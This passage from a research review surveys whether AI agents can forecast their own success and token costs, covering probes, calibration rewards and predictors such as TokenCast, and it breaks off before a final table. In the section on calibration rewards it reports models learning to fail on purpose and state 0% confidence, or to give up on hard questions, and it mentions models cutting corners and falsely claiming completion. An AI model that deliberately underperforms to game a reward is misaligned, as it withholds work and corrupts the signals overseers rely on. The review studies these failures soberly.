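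Newer models can misjudge how much space is left in their context window even when they can see how much they have used. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, gave four models a live usage indicator and let them replace parts of their history with summaries. The test used 90 questions about US government finances that required searching long documents. When told to consider summarizing only once the window was 85% full, most models waited until about that point. Without that instruction, some started much earlier. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 typically made its first summary when the window was 29% full, and Claude Opus 5.5 when it was 16% full. DeepSeek V4 Pro started at 40% of a 256,000-token limit. GPT-6.1 Sol's timing changed less.

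Summarizing early can lose information that the agent needs later. At limits of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than when the harness triggered the summaries. That is about seven questions out of 90, so part of the gap may be chance. Opus and GPT showed no comparable drop.

Devoto and colleagues never asked the models how much room they would need, so an early summary doesn't necessarily mean that a model made a bad forecast. Developers trained Kimi K3 with penalties for overly long runs, which may have taught it to save tokens whether or not space was short. Keeping the history short can also help. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, Kimi used 41% fewer input tokens and scored slightly higher when it managed its own history than when the harness did.

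When space really was running out, under a limit of 64,000 tokens, Opus 5.5 usually responded to the first warning by giving its final answer, while the other models mostly wrote a summary and kept working.

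## Do agents draw on knowledge of themselves or only on how hard a task looks?

Agents' forecasts of success seem to depend mostly on how hard a task looks for language models in general. Models have some knowledge of themselves, but the best evidence for it concerns short outputs, such as a single word or a choice between two options. Their internal activity also contains signals that predict success, though early in coding runs these signals mostly identify hard tasks.

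Psychologists divide metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, into monitoring and control. A coding agent is monitoring if it notices that it can't explain a failing test, and exercising control if it then reads more code or asks for help instead of guessing. An agent's forecast of its own success is a result of monitoring.

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of cue that people use to judge their own performance: the features of the task, the circumstances in which they do it, and the experience of doing it, such as how easily an answer came to mind. Anyone who reads a task can judge its features, but only the person doing it has that experience. Cash and colleagues argue that chatbots almost certainly have access to a task's features and almost certainly lack the experience of doing it.

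### The test for self-knowledge

A model shows self-knowledge if it predicts its own behavior better than another model does with the same information. Accurate forecasts alone don't show self-knowledge, because a model could make them just by recognizing which tasks are hard.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) ran this test on simple behavior. It asked a model to predict, without written reasoning, one property of the response it would give to a prompt. For example, if the property is the second character and the model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior. They then tested both on sets of prompts that they had left out of the training.

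| Model to predict | Accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B | Accuracy of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35% of the time and its old behavior 22% of the time, although it had seen no examples of predictions about the new behavior.

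*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself better than another model can simply because the two differ, for instance in their training data. GPT-4o might predict Llama's answers from what it would say itself, which is a poor guide. Comparing each model with a near copy would be a stricter test.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behavior by simulating its response internally and then identifying the property it was asked about. That would explain why self-prediction failed on longer responses, where models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They had to predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the main character of a story, or the length of their own response. A coding run is much longer than a movie review, and it depends on tool results that don't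 exist yet.

### Predicting a choice made after reasoning

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models with no special training predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it (p = 0.02 across four tasks). In one task, a model reasoned through an ethical dilemma ten times, and the researchers recorded how often it chose each option. They then asked it to predict its choice, this time without reasoning first.

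The advantage may not extend to every task. The paper lists an average score for self-prediction alongside the scores of ten models. If those scores show how well each model predicts models in general, self-prediction was better for predicting choices made after reasoning (69% against an average of 62%) and a particular word in an upcoming response (55% against 52%). It was slightly worse for identifying which version of a question produced a response (39% against 43%) and for guessing a secret word from clues (94% against 95%).

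The dilemmas come closest to forecasting a long task, because the model has to predict the result of reasoning it hasn't done. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. But the measure heavily penalizes confident errors, so less confident predictions could score better without containing more information. The model also chose between only two options and used no tools.

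### Knowing what it will do and whether it will work

A model could predict every word of its own patch and still be unable to predict whether the patch will pass hidden tests. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, applied a similar test to predictions of success. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether they could solve each question in six benchmarks covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific code. They then compared the models in pairs. If the predictions reflect each model's own abilities, a model that predicts it can solve a question should do better on it than one that predicts it can't.

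The more confident model did better only slightly more often than chance, and this effect disappeared after Moran and Whiting adjusted for some models being better overall. On factual questions, a single scale of apparent difficulty explained most of the variation in confidence. Models differed mainly in how hard a question had to look before they said no. Confidence matched performance mostly on questions that every model could answer or none could. Moran and Whiting conclude that Claude's self-assessments are as likely to describe Gemini's performance as its own.

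Mathematics appeared to be an exception only when a reasoning model was paired with a non-reasoning one. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models tried to solve it first. An agent can't do this for a three-hour job without doing much of the work.

The models also left some information unused. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple statistical model using surface features of an AI model's reasoning about its confidence predicted success better than the AI model's own yes-or-no answer.

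The study used yes-or-no forecasts, which don't distinguish 60% confidence from 90%, so finer forecasts might have revealed some self-knowledge. It also covered single questions rather than agents' runs. In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues, two models judged their own and each other's patches, and neither was clearly better at judging its own.

### Consistent answers can be wrong

One thing a model might know about itself is how firmly it favors an answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They compared the resulting confidence with accuracy, meaning the probability the model gave to the correct option, and with consistency:

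consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's answer, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over them. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy is only 1%.

Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics outside the training set, but the researchers now read confidence from the model's internal activity instead of its stated confidence. On arithmetic, where the new topics were close to the training data, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence followed accuracy (0.99) more closely than consistency, meaning how reliably it chose the same answer (0.84). On unfamiliar medical topics this was reversed (0.81 for accuracy and 0.94 for consistency), so its confidence was far too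 high on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

Knowing how consistently it responds gives an agent a kind of self-knowledge, because consistency is a property of the model. This knowledge wouldn't help an agent that misreads a request the same way every time.

### Noticing changes to internal activity

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested more directly whether models can observe their own internal states. Lindsey recorded a model's pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. To count as introspection, a report had to be accurate, depend on the internal state, and not come from the model reading its own output. The model also had to recognize the state internally in some way,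 for which Lindsey has only indirect evidence. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even under the best settings.

The successes may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the wording of the prompt, without directly changing its internal activity. Four open models still often reported an injection, even after being told about the difference. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this control on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

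Models can also fail to report information that a simple classifier can find in their internal activity. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activity during one of nine sentences and asked it which one. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the classifier identified the right sentence 98% of the time, while the model did so 11% of the time, which is chance. By the end of training, the classifier was right 99% of the time and the model 90%. When the researchers made the change at a deeper layer, however, the model was right only 38% of the time.

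These experiments give little reason to trust agents' forecasts of long tasks. Injecting a concept greatly disturbs a model's internal activity, but a mistaken assumption about a codebase may cause no unusual activity.

### Reading a forecast from the model's activity

To read a forecast without asking for one, researchers usually train a linear probe. They record the model's activity at some point as a long list of numbers, h, and choose weights w and a constant b so that

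probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

fits the outcomes of past attempts as closely as possible.

On short tasks these probes work well. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting whether code would pass its tests before the model had written any of it, compared with 0.66 from prompt length alone. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports 0.76 for a probe of the model's internal activity 48 tokens into its reasoning, before any answer had appeared. A predictor that used only the visible text did about as well across questions, but the internal activity still contained some information about which of two answers to the same question was right.

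Coding agents' internal activity contains information about the state of their code. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained probes on 22,714 runs by two open models. The probes' AUROC reached 0.83 for whether the current code passed all its tests, and they could predict the state of the code better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead. Silva and colleagues interpret the predictions of future code as evidence that the model anticipates its own edits. But agents made a median of only two edits per run, so the code often stays the same for many steps, and a probe that detects only the current state of the code would also predict its future state well.

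Differences in task difficulty could also account for much of the signal. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tasks from Django, a web framework, each attempted ten times. The agent solves one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates ranks 81 of the 100 pairs of a success and a failure correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, for an AUROC of 0.90. It can't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task.

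Silva and colleagues' probes scored near chance on repeated attempts at the same task, but these results came from the early steps of the runs. The activity in those steps identified which codebase the agent was working on almost perfectly, which is enough to recognize many hard tasks. For one of the two models, the data rule out a same-task AUROC above about 0.55 in the first ten turns, but not a useful signal later, when the agent has written code and run tests.

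### Does the activity hold more than the stated forecast?

For short answers, models probably hold information about their own responses that they can't report. Response length is the clearest example. Binder and colleagues' models couldn't predict it when asked, but Merzouk and colleagues used a probe to estimate it from the internal activity of smaller models before they wrote the first word. On natural-language tasks, the probe's average error was 12% to 43% lower than that of always guessing the median length. For one model on school mathematics problems, the length and wording of the prompt alone gave about half of the improvement.

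Token probabilities, which a model assigns to each possible next token, can also indicate uncertainty that its stated confidence doesn't. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, older models typically stated 90% to 100% confidence whether they were right or wrong, but their token probabilities were high significantly more often for correct answers than for wrong ones. This advantage may not carry over to agents, which produce more than a single answer token. In Li and colleagues' web research runs, token probabilities were no better than stated confidence.

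Comparisons between probes and stated forecasts give the probes an advantage, because researchers train probes on past outcomes, while a model stating a forecast usually has no record of those outcomes. To show that a model has information it isn't reporting, a study would also need to check that the probe hasn't just learned which tasks are hard.

The signals seem harder to read when the work is longer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* found that when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a more complex probe had 0.76. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) estimated how far a model had got through its reasoning, but less accurately when the reasoning was long. Part of the outcome may depend on steps the model hasn't taken yet, which its current activity can't fully reveal.

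### How people compare

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's, and that they focused on their plan for the task and neglected how long similar tasks had taken. People don't always underestimate their own times. Katt, Tawfik and colleagues (2021), in *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room*, found that nine surgeons underestimated the total time in the room by 17% across 759 operations but didn't underestimate the operating time itself.

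Agents tend to underestimate how many tokens they will need, which resembles the planning fallacy, but they don't tend to underestimate time. They also show little more optimism about themselves than about other agents. The models in *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* gave only slightly shorter time estimates for "you" than for "a frontier AI agent".

The causes probably differ too. People may ignore their memories of past tasks or, as *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* argues, remember the tasks as shorter than they were. An agent in a fresh session has no memory of its earlier runs unless the harness supplies one. Correcting people's memory of how long past tasks took is one of the few methods that improve their forecasts, which fits Garikaparthi's advice to rely on logs for agents.

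Agents do share people's tendency to be overconfident about success, especially on harder tasks. All three models that Suvarna and colleagues tested were 2 or 3 points more overconfident on the harder of two benchmarks. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that asking for confidence separately from the answer reduced overconfidence and made it vary with difficulty in a more human way.

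Chatbots sometimes judge their own accuracy at least as well as people do. Cash and colleagues had people, ChatGPT and Google's Bard predict the winners of American football games and then estimate how many of their predictions would be correct.

| Forecaster | Predictions correct | Own estimate | Average weekly error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points |
| ChatGPT | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points |
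| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points |

ChatGPT's estimate barely changed from week to week. With only 12 to 16 games a week, luck alone would move its success rate by about 13 points, so a steady estimate was the right one. Its good calibration here doesn't show that it could tell a good week from a bad one.

People had a clearer advantage when they judged work they had just done. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research, quotes Cash's example of the usual human pattern, in which someone who expects 18 correct answers and gets 15 estimates about 16 afterwards. The chatbots, if anything, tended to become more overconfident. In a drawing game, Gemini expected to identify 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.

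Not every agent fails this way. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts after losing money on Barkan and colleagues' contracts, and Yang and colleagues' household agents lowered theirs as they worked. In both cases the agents could see results. People can often sense that they are struggling before they know the result, but there is little evidence that agents can do this reliably.

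## Can an agent be trained to forecast its own success?

Training can make a small agent's forecasts much better calibrated and help it recognize earlier which tasks it will fail. But so far, training has done little to help an agent tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one. The main evidence is Hathidara's October 2026 study of agents built on a model with 7 billion parameters. The study adapts a reward that earlier researchers had used to train confidence in single answers.

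### A reward for honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training software adjusts it to make well-rewarded behavior more likely. Usually the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model's stated confidence has no effect. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The trained model answered 63% correctly, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same ECE and AUROC it would have had if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer.

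To make confidence count, Hathidara uses the reward

1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success.

| Stated confidence | Reward if it succeeds | Reward if it fails | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

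If the reward penalizes the squared difference between the agent's forecast c and the outcome Y (1 for success, 0 for failure), the agent gets the highest average reward by reporting its true chance of success, whatever that chance is. Penalizing the absolute difference instead would teach it to exaggerate. With a reward of 1 − |c − Y|, an agent with a 30% chance of success would average 0.70 for saying 0% and only 0.58 for saying 30%.

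### When failing on purpose pays

An agent rewarded only for calibration can get a perfect score by deliberately failing and stating 0% confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that small models learn to do this. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-3B only for a good Brier score, its accuracy fell almost to zero. Lin and colleagues' token forecaster learned a similar shortcut, calling every puzzle impossible.

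Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, avoids this by adding a point for a correct answer. The reward is Y − (c − Y)², and a model that has a probability p of being right and reports it honestly earns on average

p − p(1 − p) = p².

A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a reward of 0, so an honest attempt always has a higher expected reward. On HotpotQA, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and left accuracy at 62%. On six sets of unfamiliar questions, its ECE was still high at 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the untrained model and 0.46 for the model trained only to be right. Asking the model trained only to be right to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence barely helped, lowering its ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.34.

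Other methods also score a model's confidence in a single answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) used a logarithmic rule to score a model's confidence in an answer it had already given. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on RLCR and also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

Giving the Brier score too much weight in the reward can lower accuracy. When Tan and colleagues doubled its weight, the average reward for an honest attempt became p(2p − 1). This is negative when the chance of success, p, is below 50%, so the model gets a higher reward by giving up on hard questions. On a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. With equal weights, accuracy stayed close to its level under ordinary training.

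When Xuan and colleagues applied the RLCR reward to their small search agents, accuracy was lower than with ordinary training in eight of nine comparisons, despite the equal weights. For Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, it fell from 43% to 22%. The formula may explain this, because at a 10% chance of being right, p² is only 0.01, so an agent gains almost nothing by trying. These agents' forecasts looked excellent, with an AUROC of 0.94 in that example, but a model that has stopped trying to answer a question can easily predict that it will be wrong.

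Xuan and colleagues therefore designed a reward that gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. If its two confidence terms have the same weight β, a model with probability p of being correct still maximizes its average reward by reporting p. That average is p + βp², so an answer with a 10% chance of being correct earns at least 0.10 on average. Accuracy with this reward was higher than under ordinary training or within a point of it. The ECE fell in all nine comparisons but remained between 0.11 and 0.33.

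### Scoring every step by how the run ends

All of these methods compare confidence with the correctness of an answer the model gives at the same time. An agent partway through a task has to forecast an outcome that also depends on actions it hasn't taken. Hathidara's live training works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same task six times. At every step it writes one action, followed by a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the whole run will succeed.
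2. When a run ends, the software labels all of its steps with the outcome, 1 or 0.
3. Each step earns 1 − (c − Y)², plus a small bonus for writing the number in the right format.
4. The software compares each attempt's outcome, and each step's reward, with the average for the six attempts. It then adjusts the model to make whatever did better than average more likely.

The training repeats this for 120 rounds of four tasks each. Nobody has to judge whether each action was correct, which would be difficult in tasks that can be completed in many ways.

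Hathidara trained four versions with slightly different rewards, each with an extra term to stop the agent's stated confidence from collapsing to 0% or 100%. In the simplest version, this term is 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), where c is the stated confidence, and it is largest at 50%. It slightly weakens the incentive to be honest, because an agent with a 6% chance of success would maximize its reward by reporting about 19%. None of the live runs tested the reward without an extra term.

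### Results on recorded runs

Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on recordings of its own earlier runs, one per game, in three text-based environments: household chores in ALFWorld, text adventures in TextWorld and online shopping in WebShop, all simulated. The table gives the AUROC for telling steps of successful runs from steps of failed ones. The second-to-last column is for a simple predictor that uses only the step number and the length of the agent's output. The last column is for the trained agent's confidence after removing whatever those two measures explain.

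| Environment | Untrained | Trained | Step number and length only | Trained, adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

After training, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to come from a successful run. But in ALFWorld and TextWorld, the simple predictor, which doesn't use the agent's confidence, did better than the trained agent. The trained agent had still learned something else, because its adjusted AUROC stayed well above chance in all three environments, while the untrained agent's was between 0.48 and 0.53. The WebShop figures are the least certain because they depend on only about 20 steps from successful runs.

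The untrained scores also make the improvement in forecasting look larger than it was, because some of the gain came from the agent learning to give a confidence figure at all. Before training, it often left the figure out, and the scoring counted each omission as 50%. On the steps where it did give one, its AUROC was 0.61 in ALFWorld and 0.62 in TextWorld.

The untrained model's uncertainty about its next tokens, measured by their entropy, already predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.74 in ALFWorld, 0.67 in TextWorld and 0.81 in WebShop. In ALFWorld, it predicted the outcome better than the trained agent's stated confidence did, even after adjusting both for step number and length. Training may have mostly taught the agent to report uncertainty that its token probabilities already reflected.

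The choice of confidence reward made little difference to how well the forecasts ranked successes above failures. In a separate WebShop comparison, six confidence rewards gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, too close to tell apart, while training without one gave 0.56. One of the six, 1 − |c − Y|, encourages exaggerated forecasts, but these can still be in the right order.

### Calibration in live training

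In live training on ALFWorld, the agent's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 on tasks it hadn't seen. Its success rate stayed at about 20%, so it didn't learn to make its forecasts more accurate by failing on purpose.

Most of this improvement came from learning to expect failure. The untrained agent's average confidence was 48%, but only 6% of its steps belonged to successful runs. Training lowered average confidence to between 8% and 16%. The 6% share is well below 20% because successful runs are short. If every failed run used all 30 allowed steps, successful runs averaged about seven.

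The Brier score fell from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054. An agent that always stated the overall share of steps that came from successful runs (4.6% to 5.7%, depending on the version) would have scored in the same range. So over whole runs, the trained agents' forecasts were about as accurate as a well-chosen constant, though they were slightly more accurate than a constant in the first three steps.

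Confidence distinguished successful runs from failed ones somewhat better after training. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% belonged to successful runs before training and between 56% and 66% did afterward. The share stayed at 47% for a control agent that received the format bonus but no confidence reward.

### Easy task, position in the run, or a good attempt?

A high forecast can be right because the task is easy, because of when in the run it was made, or because this attempt is going well. Only a forecast that reflects how the attempt is going helps someone decide whether to stop it and start another.

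Comparing attempts at the same task removes the effect of task difficulty, but a step's position in the attempt can still distort the result. Suppose one attempt succeeds after 7 steps and another fails after 30, and the agent starts both with the same confidence and lowers it by one point at every step. The last 23 steps of the failed attempt then have lower confidence than any step of the successful one. Comparing every step of one attempt with every step of the other gives an AUROC of 0.88, even though the agent can't tell which attempt will succeed.

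Hathidara removes this effect by comparing attempts only at the same step. In the example, the successful and failed attempts have the same forecast at every step they share, so the AUROC falls to 0.5. If the agent had forecast 80% at step 5 of the successful attempt and 60% at step 5 of the failed one, the difference would be evidence of foresight.

The table applies these comparisons to live ALFWorld runs. The last column gives the range over the four trained versions.

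| What the AUROC compares | Steps used | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All successful and failed runs | First three | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| All successful and failed runs | First only | 0.56 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| Tasks, by average confidence | First three | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Attempts at the same task | First three | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Attempts at the same task, at the same step | All | 0.63 | 0.61 to 0.69 |

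The agent mainly learned to identify sooner which tasks it would fail. With random sampling turned off, the untrained agent forecast a 50% chance of success at the first step of all 64 tasks, and began to distinguish between them only after seeing how the environment responded. The trained agents could already rank the tasks by likelihood of success to some extent at the first step.

By the third step, the untrained agent was already good at ranking tasks by their chance of success, so training had less room to improve the ranking. Only one of the four trained versions ranked tasks significantly better over the first three steps. Training also didn't help with choosing which tasks to continue. Keeping only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence would have given a success rate of 36% before training and 35% to 36% after it.

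None of the four versions became significantly better at telling successful attempts from failed attempts at the same task. Hathidara had chosen in advance to use that comparison, over the first three steps, as the main test. This test was hard because all attempts at a task start from the same text and have barely diverged by the third step. The comparison at matching steps over the whole run gave the agent more information but also showed no significant improvement.

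These tests could easily have missed a modest gain. They can use only tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, both before and after training, and each version had only 7 to 13 such tasks. The untrained agent already scored above chance (0.63) at matching steps, so it could distinguish attempts a little before training.

### Other environments and a larger model

Only TextWorld showed any sign that training helped the agent distinguish successful attempts from failed ones on the same task. On tasks with both successes and failures before and after training, within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but there was no gain over the whole run.

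This is weak evidence that the confidence reward works. Averaged over all the tasks with mixed results, the trained agent's AUROC for the first three steps was 0.51, about chance, and the control agent without the confidence reward scored 0.52. Hathidara doesn't attribute the gain to the confidence reward, since the trained agent may simply have stated its confidence more consistently.

Live training on WebShop was inconclusive because fewer than 2% of runs succeeded with or without it. On ALFWorld, a 14-billion-parameter model's AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73 across all runs, a difference that chance could explain. Too few tasks had both successful and failed attempts to test whether the model could distinguish the two within a task.

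### Self-assessment in larger models

No published study appears to have trained a frontier model to forecast its success during a long run. Developers have trained large models to assess work they have already finished.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a large model to write mathematical proofs and then grade its own work as 0, 0.5 or 1. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The quality of the proof determined 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment determined 24%. The model could therefore earn 0.24 for a worthless proof if it admitted the flaws, but nothing if it claimed full marks.

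On problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model attempted each problem 32 times and picked the best attempt by its own grades. The verifier that had supplied the training rewards scored these picks well above the average attempt, so by that verifier's standard, the model's grades did distinguish good proofs from bad ones. But the self-assessment reward depends on the absolute difference between the model's grade and the verifier's. Like 1 − |c − Y|, it favors committing to a verdict over giving a calibrated probability.

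OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report, after answering, whether it had followed its instructions or cut corners. OpenAI found these reports very likely to be accurate. They cover what the model has already done, so they could help with false claims of completion, but they don't give the probability that unfinished work will succeed.

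## Do separate predictors do better than the agent itself?

A separate predictor is a statistical model, usually trained on records of past runs, that forecasts how an agent's run will go. The best-tested one forecasts the remaining tokens about as accurately as the agent before a run starts, and much more accurately once the run is under way. A predictor of success can also be far better calibrated than an agent's stated confidence, though it is only somewhat better at telling successes from failures.

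### Adding up the cost of a run

*TokenCast* (September 2026) divides a run into segments, each made up of one or more consecutive calls to the model. Three numbers describe a segment: the number of calls, n; the tokens it adds to the conversation, g; and the remaining cost, b. If the segment's first call has an input of L tokens, the segment uses

n × L + b

tokens in total. When segment B follows segment A, the two combine into a single segment with

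n = n_A + n_B,
g = g_A + g_B,
b = b_A + b_B + n_B × g_A.

The last term counts the input tokens used to reread earlier context. If the early steps add 8,000 tokens of context and 20 calls follow, those calls process 20 × 8,000 = 160,000 extra input tokens. The following invented example works through the whole sum.

| | Calls (n) | First input (L) | Context added (g) | Remaining cost (b) | Total tokens |
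|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 5 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| Segment B | 20 | 18,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 460,000 |
| Both | 25 | 10,000 | 18,000 | 280,000 | 530,000 |

The formula is exact, but it needs numbers from segments that haven't happened yet, so TokenCast has to predict them. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Their inputs include the wording of the task, the latest actions and their results, the tokens used so far and the state of the agent's to-do list. One set of trees predicts the remaining total directly, another predicts the segments, and a final model combines the two forecasts. Before the run, predicting by segment was slightly worse than predicting the total directly, but it was better once some calls had finished.

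In one recorded run, Qwen3.8-27B had to answer a question about a long document and save the answer in a file. It wrote the answer on its first call but couldn't create the file because one with that name already existed. Replacing the file and checking the result took five more calls, each rereading about 130,000 tokens. The forecast for the whole run rose from 526,000 tokens at the start to 835,000 after the failed save, and the run used 787,000.

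### Before the run and during it

The researchers collected 11,712 runs by six models on 240 tasks, which covered coding, search, exam questions and questions about long documents. They compared TokenCast with the agent's own estimates, which they obtained using a version of Bai and colleagues' method, and with three methods they adapted that were originally designed to predict the length of a single response.

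Compared with whichever of these four did best in each case, TokenCast's average error was 2% higher before the run and 28% lower after each call. This is a strict test because nobody knows in advance which of the four will do best. In the published errors, TokenCast's error before the run was lower than that of the agent's own estimates alone in 11 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. During the run it was lower in all 24, by an average of 35%.

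The table gives average forecast errors on SWE-bench Verified, in thousands of tokens. Errors during the run are for forecasts of the remaining tokens. The "past median" column is for a forecaster that always predicts the median from earlier runs by the same model on the same benchmark.

| Model | When | Past median | Agent's own estimate | TokenCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Before | 179 | 152 | 144 |
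| | During | 130 | 126 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before | 171 | 139 | 151 |
| | During | 133 | 122 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Before | 193 | 164 | 158 |
| | During | 151 | 132 | 70 |

Across all six models, the agents' own estimates on these tasks beat the past median by 12% to 22% before the run, but by only 2% to 13% during it. During the run, TokenCast beat it by 30% to 54%. The agents therefore learned something useful from reading the task, but made little use of the record of their own work. GPT, Claude and Gemini ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so more reasoning might have improved their estimates.

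TokenCast also gave better ranges. Its 90% ranges for GPT-5.4, made before the run, contained the true token total 82% of the time, against 53% for the agent's own. But TokenCast's ranges were wider, averaging 752,000 tokens against 354,000. The researchers had widened them using the results of other tasks, and they didn't adjust the agent's ranges. TokenCast still did better on a score that penalizes both width and misses, but the test doesn't show how good the agent's ranges would be after the same adjustment.

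### Stopping runs that will exceed the budget

To test whether its forecasts could save money, *TokenCast* replayed 288 coding runs by GPT-5.4 under seven token budgets. With a fixed budget alone, a run continues until it finishes or reaches the limit. With the forecasts, it also stops as soon as the tokens already used plus the forecast remainder exceed the budget. The paper used other runs to choose whether this rule would use a low, middle or high forecast.

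At a budget of 234,000 tokens, half of the runs finished under either policy, but TokenCast cut average use from 191,000 tokens per run to 141,000. Over the seven budgets, it saved between 8% and 35% of tokens, averaging 21%, and at each one the same share of runs finished as under the fixed budget. Stopping early can't help a run finish, so TokenCast can't have stopped any run that would have finished within its budget.

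However, the replay counted a run as finished if it reached its recorded end, whether or not it had solved the task. GPT-5.4 solved only 36% to 41% of these tasks, depending on the harness, so the replay doesn't show how the rule affects the cost per solved task.

Using the agent's own forecasts in the same way was worse than using none. At the 234,000-token budget, only 30% of runs finished, and runs used an average of 228,000 tokens, including 128,000 for forecasting. Asking the agent for forecasts less often would use fewer tokens. TokenCast needs no extra calls to the model, and its roughly 20 forecasts per run took 33 milliseconds in total.

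### Predicting success from token probabilities

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, forecast success instead of cost. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, uses the probabilities that a model assigned to its own tokens during a run. It turns them into 48 features of four kinds:

- how the model's confidence changes from step to step
- how much it varies within a step
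- how high and how steady it is at the first and last steps
- the overall shape of the run, such as the number of steps

The method then fits a logistic model, which has the same formula as a linear probe but uses these features instead of internal activity. A reduced version drops the features that add little and typically keeps 15 to 25. The researchers chose a simple model because they had at most 500 runs per benchmark. In tests with 100 to 400 runs, neural networks had larger errors and more variable results.

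The table compares the agent's stated confidence with the reduced version on three question sets: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

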